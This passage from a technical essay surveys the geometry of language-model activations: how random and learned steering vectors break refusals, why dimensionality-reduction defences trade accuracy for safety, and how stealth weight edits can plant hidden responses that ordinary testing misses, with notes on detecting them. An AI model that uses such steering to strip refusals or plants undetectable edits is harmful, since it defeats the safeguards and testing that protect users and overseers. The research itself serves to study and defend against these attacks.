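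On average, a random vector has 15/4,096, or about 0.4%, of its squared length in the sharp directions. At strength 0.75, it pushes the model along those directions by 4.5% of a, which could matter if the model is sensitive enough to them. Contrastive vectors have about 3 to 14 times this share, so the calculation for random vectors understates how much contrastive vectors disturb the model.

Sharp directions explain erratic behaviour better than they explain harmful answers. When Azizi and colleagues used only the sharp part of a vector to push Qwen away from refusing, 2% of the replies complied fully and 40% were incoherent partial answers. Llama still refused every request. The judge in the random-vector experiment counted incoherent replies as safe, so sharp directions are at most part of the explanation for the harmful answers it recorded.

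Steering along sharp directions made the wrong first word more probable than the right one on 53% to 100% of inputs, which Azizi and colleagues describe as reversing the intended behaviour. But random vectors did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The improvement in the generated text after removing the sharp part is therefore stronger evidence than these reversal rates.

Three of these four studies examine vectors built for a purpose, so their explanations may not apply to random ones. A direct test would be to remove either the refusal direction or the sharp directions from each random vector that broke a refusal, and check which removal restores the refusal.

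### Small changes that do almost nothing

Small random changes to activations are often harmless. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an early-layer activation of GPT-2, a small older language model, in random directions. The model's next-word predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel call this range of little change an activation plateau.

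High dimension doesn't explain the plateau. When Heimersheim and Mendel started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the model's predictions began to change immediately. The space had the same dimension and the directions were just as random, so the plateau must come from something the network has learned to do around real activations.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that activation space divides into large stable regions, where the output hardly changes, separated by boundaries where it changes quickly. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features. Even those that imitated the statistics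 of real activations had no stable regions around them.

The steering experiments moved activations close to the edge of GPT-2's plateau or beyond it. A perpendicular vector rotates an activation by 27 degrees at strength 0.5, 37 degrees at 0.75 and 63 degrees at 2. The comparison is rough because Heimersheim and Mendel changed a single token at an early layer of a much smaller model, while Korznikov and colleagues changed almost every token at a middle layer. Such a plateau can end abruptly. When Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) gradually turned the activation for one input into that for another, the output could stay almost constant for most of the way and then change suddenly. A model's output at half the intended steering strength may therefore be a poor guide to its output at full strength.

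In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how the plateau's width depends on direction. In six models, they rotated activations towards one direction or a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's activation had changed by a set amount. Some directions were far more sensitive than others, by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the change in the model's predictions.

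They modelled the response as a function of

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p + …

where each v is the perturbation's component along one direction and each w is that direction's sensitivity. With p = 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either direction alone. With a larger p, the mixture has less effect. For pairs of random directions, the median p was 2.0, and for pairs of contrastive directions it was 2.3. Concentrating a change on one meaningful direction is thus more disruptive than spreading it out.

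The difference is modest, though. Under this formula, a change spread evenly over n perpendicular, equally sensitive directions must be n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a change along one of them to have the same effect. For n = 4,096 and p = 2.3, that is 1.7 times as long. The reassuring argument uses a factor of √4,096, or 64, which is right for the movement along one chosen direction but not for the total disturbance. (The 1.7 extrapolates from measurements on pairs, and the total disturbance of a late layer is not the same thing as a lost refusal.)

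Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the pattern as error correction. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions has to suppress the small overlaps between features while still responding to real ones. They also consider other explanations. Training may simply have produced broad stable regions, or later layers may pull unusual activations back towards typical ones.

### Autoencoder errors and the choice of random baseline

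Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce activations exactly. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their autoencoder reconstructions, which changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. The result seemed to show that random errors are harmless and that autoencoder errors are unusually damaging.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that much of the gap between the effects of autoencoder errors and random changes came from how the random directions were chosen. Gurnee's random vectors had no preferred direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim generated pairs of artificial activations with the covariance of real ones and used the difference within each pair as a random direction. Changes along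 these directions altered the predictions much more than Gurnee's did. At layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the autoencoder error, although the match varied considerably between layers.

Lee and Heimersheim also corrected part of the earlier work on plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that moving an activation towards another real one changes the output sooner than moving it towards a random one. But both movements partly subtract the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that did not involve the original activation, they found minimal difference between real and covariance-matched random directions.

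Autoencoder errors are not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector. But comparing lengths alone is not enough to show that an error is unusually harmful, because random vectors of the same length can have different effects depending on the distribution they come from.

In the safety experiment, Korznikov and colleagues drew their random vectors with no preferred direction. In GPT-2, such vectors have a weaker effect than random vectors with the covariance of real activations. If larger models respond similarly, vectors with that covariance would break more refusals at the same strength. They would then be a better baseline for contrastive steering vectors, which are differences between real activations.

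## What near-orthogonal directions and wider hidden layers imply for steering

Steering a model on one concept is useful only if it leaves the model's other concepts roughly unchanged. High dimension helps, because a space of d dimensions has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. But two perpendicular steering vectors can still have the same effect, and there is little evidence that wider layers make it easier to steer a model away from refusing.

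### How many directions fit

No more than d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but allowing small overlaps raises that limit enormously. Suppose we draw N random directions. The chance that a given pair has a cosine beyond t, positive or negative, is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/2), and there are fewer than N²/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that overlap too much is therefore less than N² · exp(−dt²/2). This is below 1 whenever N is at most

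exp(dt²/4)

so at least one set of N directions has no such pair. For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions with every cosine below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with every cosine below 0.2.

Picking the directions one at a time guarantees even more of them. Each one rules out only the directions whose cosine with it is beyond ±0.1, about 14 in 100 billion, so at least 7 billion fit. In 2,048 dimensions, the same argument guarantees only about 170,000.

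### Storing more concepts than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, language models make use of this room. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe the idea as follows. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction, or feature, that overlaps slightly with the others. Leaving out noise, an activation is then a sum

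x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

where each v is a feature of length 1 and each f is its strength. For any given text, most of the strengths are close to zero.

A later layer can read a feature's strength from the component of x along that feature. The reading also includes interference, the sum of the other features' strengths, each multiplied by that other feature's cosine with the one being read. If s features are active with strength 1 and their cosines have random signs, the interference is typically about √(s/d). The table shows the interference for d = 4,096.

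| Features active at once | Typical false reading of an absent feature | Largest false reading among a million absent features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 2.4 |

With ten active features, a threshold of 0.5 separates them from a million absent ones. With 100 active features, some absent ones would exceed the threshold and look present. The number of stored features matters much less, because increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the largest false reading by only about half.

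The calculation depends on the overlaps having random signs. If they all have the same sign, ten active features can produce a false reading of nearly 1, even if every cosine is below 0.1.

The same geometry makes steering selective. In 4,096 dimensions, a push along one feature typically changes the reading of any other by only 1/64 as much. But with a million stored features, the squares of these small changes sum to about 244 times the squared change in the target feature. Steering therefore stays selective only if small readings have little effect on later layers.

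### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. Suppose a vector g makes a model write code, and a vector n, perpendicular to g and of the same length, has no effect. Then g + n and g − n are perpendicular to each other, but if the model responds linearly, both have the same effect as g.

A 2024 experiment found something similar on a much larger scale in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. It started from a steering vector of length 7 that made the model reply in Python code. The search method, from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, looks for fixed-length vectors that change a later layer's activations as much as possible. The experimenter then searched for more vectors that reproduced the first one's effect on the later layer, requiring each to be exactly perpendicular to all the earlier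 ones.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. With most of the first 800 or so, the model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with code, such as a Python class named "Bomb". Quality then declined, and most vectors after about number 1,030 led to refusals or actual instructions instead of code. Two other behaviours, replying as an alien species and setting science problems, also seemed to have about 800 vectors each.

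A single coding direction could explain this. Its squared cosines with any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so no more than 11 such vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with it. But 800 can each have a cosine of 1/√800, or 0.035, and 1,558 can each have 0.025. A random vector in this space typically has a cosine of 0.022 with it, positive or negative, so an engineer who compared one of the 800 vectors with the coding direction would see an overlap barely above chance.

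The vectors' length could make up for their small overlap with the coding direction. With a cosine of 0.035, a vector of length 20 moves the activation by 0.7 along that direction. The vectors were about that long, and when the experimenter shortened them to 7, the model refused as usual.

The effect depends on more than a vector's component along the coding direction, so the simplest version of this explanation is wrong. If that component alone determined the effect, an average of several vectors should also produce code, because it keeps their average component along that direction. But the model refused when given the average of the first 20 vectors. Averages of n vectors worked only after the experimenter multiplied them by √n, which restores the original length.

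Random vectors would provide another test. If moving 0.7 along one direction were enough to produce code, about 5% of random vectors of length 20 would do so, but only about 2 in a million of length 7. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors* reports that random vectors as long as its learned ones usually just rephrase the model's answer, if they change it at all. This fits the prediction for length 7, but the coding experiment reported no results for random vectors of length 20. A vector's effect probably doesn't depend on its length alone. A discussion of *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* mentions learned vectors whose results are sometimes much more erratic than those of random vectors eight times as long.

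A nonlinear response could fit all these observations. For example, if the effect grows with the square of the push in each of many directions, shortening a vector from length 20 to 7 would leave 12% of its effect, and averaging 20 perpendicular vectors would leave about 5%. Restoring the original length would restore the effect.

If a single direction produces the response, a defender can stop all 800 vectors by filtering that direction out of the activations, but removing one direction achieves almost nothing if the response involves hundreds of them.

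### What behaviour reveals about a steering vector

The example with g and n generalizes. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) assumes that a small steering vector v changes the model's next-token scores by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then v and v + βn have the same effect for every number β, so we can't identify the "true" steering vector for a concept from the model's outputs.

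The proof requires the rank of J to be less than d, so that at least one direction has no effect on any score. But J may have full rank, because it has only d columns and one row per token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. J also changes with the prompt, and n must leave the scores unchanged for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is low, meaning that many directions have very small effects. In that case, different vectors would be hard, but not impossible, to tell apart in practice.

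One experiment used steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Classifiers scored the traits in the resulting text. Adding a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector changed the scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

Adding a perpendicular vector barely changed the classifiers' outputs but had a much larger effect on the next-token scores. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector shifted these scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. In Llama, it shifted them 54% to 84% as much.

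Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this shift was still smaller than the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. In a model equally sensitive to all directions, the shift from adding would therefore be about 0.71 times the shift from replacing. For Qwen, the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73, as expected if there were no inert space.

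Their estimate of the inert space's size is also unreliable. They collected activations for 200 prompts and counted a direction as inert if the activations barely varied along it. Since 200 prompts can't span more than 200 dimensions, this method would label at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions inert regardless of how the model used them. The random vectors that broke Llama's refusals lay almost entirely in this supposedly inert part.

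*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. Braun used seven kinds of prompt to build steering vectors for 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the same behaviour, different kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions. These vectors worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. They may still share a component that produces most of the effect. Steering was less reliable when individual examples gave different directions, which Braun attributes to behaviours that no single direction represents well.

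Engineers can also choose steering vectors by their effect on later layers instead of by their angles to known directions. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* does this with the Jacobian between two layers. From a single prompt about a phishing email, the method found vectors that weakened refusals in several other categories of harm.

### Orthogonality in random data

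Some researchers have treated perpendicular directions as evidence of how a model organises concepts. Park et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models and related the hierarchy of meanings to perpendicular directions. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

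Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern where it should not occur. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. The pattern also appeared when they made up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and when they replaced the model's trained word vectors with random numbers.

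One cause is whitening, which first rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If there are no more words than dimensions, whitening can make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the words mean. Gemma has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't do this completely. But even random directions in that space have cosines of about 0.022. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the cosines must be clearly smaller than this to be evidence about the model. Their criticism applies to this geometric evidence and doesn't show that steering along such directions fails.

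### Whether wider layers make refusals easier to remove

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that high dimension also creates a weakness. They claim that abstract concepts such as safety have a clear linear direction only in models with wide enough layers, and that an attacker can find that direction and steer the model against it.

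Teo and colleagues' main evidence comes from linear probes, which classify an input by a weighted sum of its activation's coordinates, using learned weights. They trained probes on several models to distinguish prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones, then tested the probes on emotions left out of training. Probes were clearly more accurate on models with more than 2,000 dimensions than on narrower ones. The researchers chose emotion because some of the small models have no safety-trained version.

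However, the wider models also had more parameters overall and came from different families, so model size or better training data could equally explain the clearer directions. Isolating the effect of width would require models that differ in little else.

The steering results don't show the expected trend either. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model still refused when Teo and colleagues steered it against refusal.

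| Model | Dimensions of its activations | Harmful requests refused under steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | 1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 3,072 | 41% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3% |

The narrowest model refused least often. It may have been weak at refusing to begin with. A safety classifier also rated 27% of its steered replies as safe, compared with 14% for Llama-2-7B. But the result shows that an attacker doesn't need a wide layer to remove refusals.

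Comparisons within a model family are also inconclusive. With the ordinary steering method that Pham and colleagues used as a baseline, attacks succeeded on 78% of harmful requests for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 83% for the 3B version, which has 3,072 dimensions. For Qwen2.5, they succeeded on 87% with 2,048 dimensions and 86% with 3,584. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

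Teo and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on N examples. For linear functions with weight vectors no longer than L, they show that it is at most about

L√(d/N)

if the activations are normally distributed. They conclude that an effective steering vector should be harder to find in fewer dimensions.

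The formula gives an upper limit on the ability to fit random labels, so it doesn't show that real concepts are easier to find in a wider layer. A real concept may be easy to find even in a narrow one. Greater capacity also makes overfitting easier, so with a fixed number of examples, a wider layer gives less assurance that the direction found is the right one. The limit also grows with d only if activations get longer as the layer gets wider. If they all have length 1, the limit is L/√N in every dimension.

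Extra dimensions can make the attacker's task harder. The attacker estimates the refusal direction as the difference between two average activations. If each average covers 128 prompts and each coordinate varies independently with standard deviation 1, the error in the estimate has a length of about 5.7 in 2,048 dimensions and 8 in 4,096. If the true difference has length 8 in both cases, the cosine between the estimate and the truth falls from 0.82 to 0.71. Wider layers help this attacker only if the true difference grows enough to outweigh the extra noise.

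### Reducing dimensions as a defence

Teo and colleagues tested two defences that reduce dimension. The first changes one attention head in each affected layer. An attention head moves information between tokens by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The defence multiplies these vectors by a random matrix that shortens them (from 128 coordinates to 64 in Llama) while roughly preserving the distances between them. The second defence, called a bottleneck, compresses the whole activation to half its dimensions after the first layer, then expands it again.

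The researchers then fine-tuned the models, mainly to refuse harmful requests. The bottleneck training also included harmless requests with normal answers. The steering attack is meant to make a model answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-1.1-7B | Qwen2-7B |
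| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no attack | 97% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 99% / 1% |
| Original, attacked | 3% / 100% | 41% / 62% | 11% / 91% |
| Fine-tuned only, attacked | 66% / 91% | 37% / 87% | 14% / 91% |
| Random projection, attacked | 94% / 63% | 90% / 55% | 89% / 76% |
| Bottleneck, attacked | 95% / 30% | 82% / 41% | 23% / 74% |

(The fine-tuned row uses the same training as the random projection.)

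The random projection restored refusals of harmful requests in all three models, but the attacked models refused more than half of the harmless ones. Even without an attack, the projected Llama refused 28% of harmless requests. For Llama, fine-tuning alone accounted for about two thirds of the recovery. The bottleneck worked well on Llama but did little for Qwen2-7B.

Lower dimension may not be the reason the projection works. The projection affects only one of Llama's 32 attention heads per layer, and the activations where the attacker adds the vector keep all 4,096 dimensions. The choice of head also matters, since projecting a different head to the same 64 dimensions gave refusal rates under attack ranging from 55% to 91%.

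Teo and colleagues attribute the protection to a less linear representation of safety. Probes for harmful requests did become less accurate on the defended Llama and Gemma models. But in Qwen2-7B, probe accuracy fell only slightly, even though the projection raised refusals under attack to 89%.

The defences can also make models less accurate on ordinary tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the projection cut Llama's accuracy from 24% to 2% and Qwen's from 82% to 28%. The bottleneck lowered Llama's accuracy only to 21%, but it also lowered Qwen's to 28%. The protection does not extend to attacks through the prompt. GCG, the gradient-based prompt attack, succeeded on 42% of requests to the original Llama, 43% with the bottleneck and 53% with the projection.

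### Steering better by adding dimensions

Abdullaev and Nguyen, two of the three researchers behind these defences, later worked with Pham on a method that improves steering by adding dimensions. It has four steps:

1. Multiply the activation x by a random matrix A to get a longer vector, usually with 8,192 coordinates.
2. Apply a function that leaves positive coordinates unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed factor, such as 0.7.
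3. Add a steering vector computed from average differences in this larger space.
4. Undo the function and the matrix to return to the original space.

The extra dimensions have no effect on their own, because without the second step, the method would add A times the ordinary steering vector and then undo A, which is the same as adding the ordinary vector. Any improvement has to come from the function's bend at zero.

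Because of this bend, the averages also reflect how widely a feature varies. Suppose a feature has strength 1 or −1 with equal probability in harmful requests and 0 in harmless ones. Its average is zero in both groups, so ordinary steering vectors don't capture it. If the function multiplies negative values by 0.5, the average becomes 0.25 for harmful requests and stays zero for harmless ones. Pham and colleagues prove a general version of this for independent, normally distributed features.

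The measured gains are mostly modest. Across five models, the method raised the success rate of attacks on 100 harmful requests by 1 to 6 percentage points over ordinary steering. When the researchers steered only the prompt, the success rate rose by up to 4 points on four models and fell by nearly 2 on the other. In a truthfulness test, the gains were about 2 to 4 points, or one or two of roughly 40 questions.

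The method worked better on multiple-choice questions about six behaviours in Gemma-2-9B. Of the three methods tested, it reduced the probability of the targeted answer the most for all six behaviours and increased it the most for five. For hallucination, it lowered the average probability of the targeted answer to 0.08, compared with 0.24 for ordinary steering.

Replacing the standard function with either of two functions based on cubing the coordinates raised the attack success rate on one model from 90% to 95% and 99%, but the model's output was often repetitive or corrupted.

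These gains are compatible with the defence results because neither study changes dimension alone. The defences also retrain the model, and the new steering method adds a nonlinear function. If the projection protects a model by making its representation of safety less linear, steering in the larger space might still find that representation. Attacking the projected models with the new steering method would test this.

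## Separating one input from all others: repairs and hidden edits

Steering changes a model's response to every input. Changing the response to only one input requires separating that input's activation from all others. In high dimensions, a single flat boundary can usually do this. Developers can use such a boundary to correct a mistake without retraining the model, and attackers can use it to hide a harmful response.

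### How many points a plane can split

In d dimensions, a plane (strictly, a hyperplane) can split d + 1 points into two groups in any way, provided the points are in general position, meaning that no plane contains more than d of them. A plane gives each point x a score w·x + b, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Together, w and b contain d + 1 numbers. Requiring a score of 1 or −1 at each of the d + 1 points gives d + 1 linear equations in these numbers, which always have a solution for points in general position.

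With d + 2 points, at least one split is impossible. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the possible splits for any number of points in general position. Exactly half of all splits are possible for 2(d + 1) points, and the share falls quickly as more points are added. With d = 4,096, half of the splits are possible for 8,194 points, but fewer than 1 in 10⁷⁰ are possible for 10,000. A linear probe trained on 1,000 of these 4,096-dimensional activations can therefore fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

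Correcting one mistake requires only a split that puts the mistake on one side and everything else on the other. That split remains possible for far larger sets.

### Cutting off one random point

Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved this for points drawn independently and uniformly from a ball of radius 1. To cut a point x off from M others, choose a number r between 0 and 1 and proceed as follows:

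1. The smaller ball of radius r has a share r^d of the volume, so x lies outside it with probability 1 − r^d.
2. Place a plane at distance r from the centre, perpendicular to the line from the centre to x. If x is outside the smaller ball, it lies beyond this plane.
3. The plane cuts a cap off the ball. The cap fits inside half a ball of radius ρ = √(1 − r²), so it has at most a share ρ^d/2 of the volume.
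4. Each of the other points misses the cap with probability at least 1 − ρ^d/2.

The plane therefore separates x from all M other points with probability at least

(1 − r^d)(1 − ρ^d/2)^M

With d = 50 and r = 0.8, ρ is 0.6. The chance that x lies too close to the centre is about 1 in 70,000, and each other point has at most a 4 in a trillion chance of landing in the cap. The probability of separating x from a billion other points is therefore at least 99.6%. In 100 dimensions, the same r gives a lower bound of 99.7% for 10²⁰ other points.

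This works because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 50 dimensions, the other points typically extend only about 0.14 in the direction of x, so hardly any reach 0.8.

The same can hold for every point at once. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) calculate in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that, for 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, the probability is above 99% that a plane can separate each point from all the others.

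Other distributions behave similarly. Gorban and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube and from a Gaussian, and counted how many points a plane of this kind separated from all the others.

| Dimension | Ball, guaranteed probability | Cube, measured share | Gaussian, measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 41% | 27% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98% |

The proved bounds can be much weaker than these measurements. For a uniform cube in 4,096 dimensions, Gorban and Tyukin's formula guarantees 99% separation from only about 5,000 points, and they call such estimates far from optimal. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) covers further families of distributions. But no theorem can help if the data contain near-copies of the point to be separated.

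### Correcting a single error

*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) describes a corrector as a small unit attached to an existing system. It reads the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs, and changes the decision when a case looks like a known error. Its weights can come from a single formula, Fisher's linear discriminant:

w = C⁻¹(y − m)

Here y is the activation for the error, and m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of activations in normal operation. Multiplying by C⁻¹ accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others.

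Gorban and colleagues tested correctors on a network that detects pedestrians. The correctors used 4,096-dimensional activations to cancel false alarms. The simplest corrector used the plane from the ball theorem, without the covariance matrix. It removed the chosen false alarm but also rejected an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 real pedestrians in the training set. If the activations had filled a 4,096-dimensional ball, even one wrong rejection would have been extremely unlikely.

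The activations varied in far fewer directions. Only 13 principal components were significant by one standard criterion and 45 by another. For 114,000 points in a ball, the bound guarantees at least a 54% probability of separation in 13 dimensions and more than 99.99% in 45.

Fisher's formula worked much better. The researchers reduced the activations to 50 principal components and built 25 correctors, each meant to remove one false alarm. Every corrector removed its false alarm and kept all 114,000 pedestrians. A single corrector could remove 25 false alarms without losing a pedestrian, but only with more than 87 components.

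For each new video, the researchers trained one linear unit to remove all the false alarms. In one video, the unit removed all 31 and lost one of 490 correct detections. In another, it removed all nine but lost 118 of 4,288 correct detections, which is a poor trade for a system meant to avoid hitting people. The researchers trained each unit on the same false alarms it removed, so these figures don't show how well it would remove new ones.

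Correctors don't always need high dimension. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives computable bounds for correctors that work on low-dimensional, possibly nonlinear summaries of the data.

### One altered response in a language model

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small change to a language model's weights can alter its response to one chosen prompt while leaving other responses almost unchanged. A developer could use such an edit to correct a false statement, but an attacker with access to the weights could use one to plant a response that ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reveal.

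They tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-J 6B and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture from the other two. In one experiment, they added 10,000 edits to each model at once, then counted how many other prompts activated any of the edits. These other prompts were passages from Wikipedia and 10,877 factual prompts similar to the edited ones.

| Model | Edits that worked | Wikipedia passages that activated an edit | Similar prompts that activated an edit | Proved limit for one edit, similar prompts |
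| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 0 | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 0 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 100% | 0 | 0.06% | 0.48% |

The proved limits are for a single edit, yet all 10,000 edits together stayed below them.

Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed either. Sutton and colleagues made three versions of GPT-J with one edit each and measured how well each predicted 10,000 varied texts. The scores matched the original model's to four decimal places. On a short science test, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 48.4%, and just disabling the small part of the network that the edit replaces caused the same drop. Scores on a harder exam stayed at about 12.6%, but this is weak evidence because the model was barely better than guessing.

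### The intrinsic dimension that matters

Sutton and colleagues predict selectivity from a measure of intrinsic dimension based on separating pairs of points. Draw two activations x and y independently, and place a plane through y, perpendicular to the line from the centre to y. The plane fails to cut y off from x if (x − y)·y is at least 0. Their measure, here called k, is

k = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

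where P is the probability for a random pair and δ adjusts how strict the test is. For a uniform d-dimensional ball and δ = 0, k is exactly d. Each additional unit of k halves the probability of failure.

The theorem scales all activations to length 1. In its simplest form, it considers an edit that responds only when an activation has a cosine of at least 1 − θ with the activation of the chosen prompt. For δ = −4θ + 2θ², a random prompt activates the edit with a probability of at most

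2^(−(1 + k)/2)

To see why, call this probability p. Two independent prompts both activate the edit with probability p². When they do, their activations point in nearly the same direction as the chosen prompt's, and so in nearly the same direction as each other. They are then close enough to count as a failure in the definition of k, which happens with probability 2^(−(1 + k)). So p² can't exceed 2^(−(1 + k)), and taking the square root gives the bound.

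Keeping false activations below 1 in 1,000 takes a k of about 19, and keeping them below 1 in a million takes about 39. The limits in the table correspond to a k of only 14 to 17, while the models' activations have 2,048 or 4,096 coordinates. If k were 4,096, the limit would be about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶.

The number of coordinates is a poor guide to how well activations separate, because coordinates that hardly vary, or that vary together, add little separation. Separation also depends on the prompts. If a tenth of all prompts produced nearly the same activation, at least 1% of pairs would fail the separation test, and k could not exceed 5.6 however many coordinates the model had. Wikipedia passages are more varied than the factual prompts, and their proved limits correspond to a higher k of 17 to 21.

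In the three models, k was low in early layers and highest about halfway through, where edits worked best. A high k makes both precise repairs and hidden edits easier. Reducing the number of coordinates does not necessarily reduce either effect. For example, the random projection that Teo and colleagues tested as a defence roughly preserves distances, so it could leave k almost unchanged.

An exception is an edit that responds to a random direction instead of a real input's activation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use such directions in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* to give a vision model a secret response that identifies stolen copies, or to make it unusable without a small patch in the corner of each picture. The nominal d helps here because ordinary activations are nearly perpendicular to a random direction. If the activations' total variance stays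 fixed, the bound on false activations shrinks roughly as 1/d. The picture that triggers the response has to be constructed for the purpose. In the experiments on marking models, no ordinary picture produced as strong a response as this trigger.

### When a repair is too selective

Users rarely repeat a prompt word for word, so a repair that works for only one wording is of limited use. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested weight edits, written by leading AI models, that made a language model perform simple tasks such as naming antonyms or capitals. The edits raised average accuracy from 0.3% to about 90%, similar to showing the model 16 examples in the prompt. On a question-and-answer wording that Claude Fable 5.1 had not seen, accuracy with its edits fell to 13%, while showing examples in the prompt still gave 89%.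 According to the paper, this happened because the edits detected the format of the original prompts.

This problem affects defenders much more than attackers, who can choose the exact wording that triggers a hidden response. A defender wants a repair to cover every version of a mistake.

An edit that changes few weights isn't necessarily selective. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI model changed only 0.016% of another model's weights and raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the paper's own experiments, an AI agent changed at most 0.0084% of a small model's weights to improve its answers to differential equations. On one type of equation, the score for matching the reference answers rose by 24% to 32%, but the share of correct solutions did not change. The edits had mostly brought the model's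 notation closer to that of the reference answers.

### What held-out tests can miss

Suppose a model gives no harmful response to 10,000 prompts that resemble ordinary use. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This average-case guarantee can still hold after someone plants a hidden response, because ordinary users almost never send the triggering prompt. It does not protect against an attacker who knows the prompt and sends it.

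Sutton and colleagues (2024) also prove a bound for attackers who choose the trigger at random. Any fixed test prompt activates the edit with probability at most 2^(−(1 + k)/2), where k now describes the range of possible triggers. If k is 60, a million test prompts have at most a 0.07% chance of finding the edit. If k is 20, the bound guarantees nothing beyond about 1,500 prompts, although the edit may still be very hard to find.

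Searching more aggressively for bad behaviour doesn't always help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried ten kinds of attack on ten small test models, some with a planted behaviour and some without. Each attack produced 100 replies per model, and another AI model judged whether the replies showed the behaviour. Models with and without the planted behaviour showed it at indistinguishable rates.

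Other methods examine the model's internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that needs no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. However, the evaluation used a fixed pool of 518 prompt groups, a few of which were deliberately close to a trigger. It is therefore unclear how well the detector would find a trigger unlike anything in the pool.

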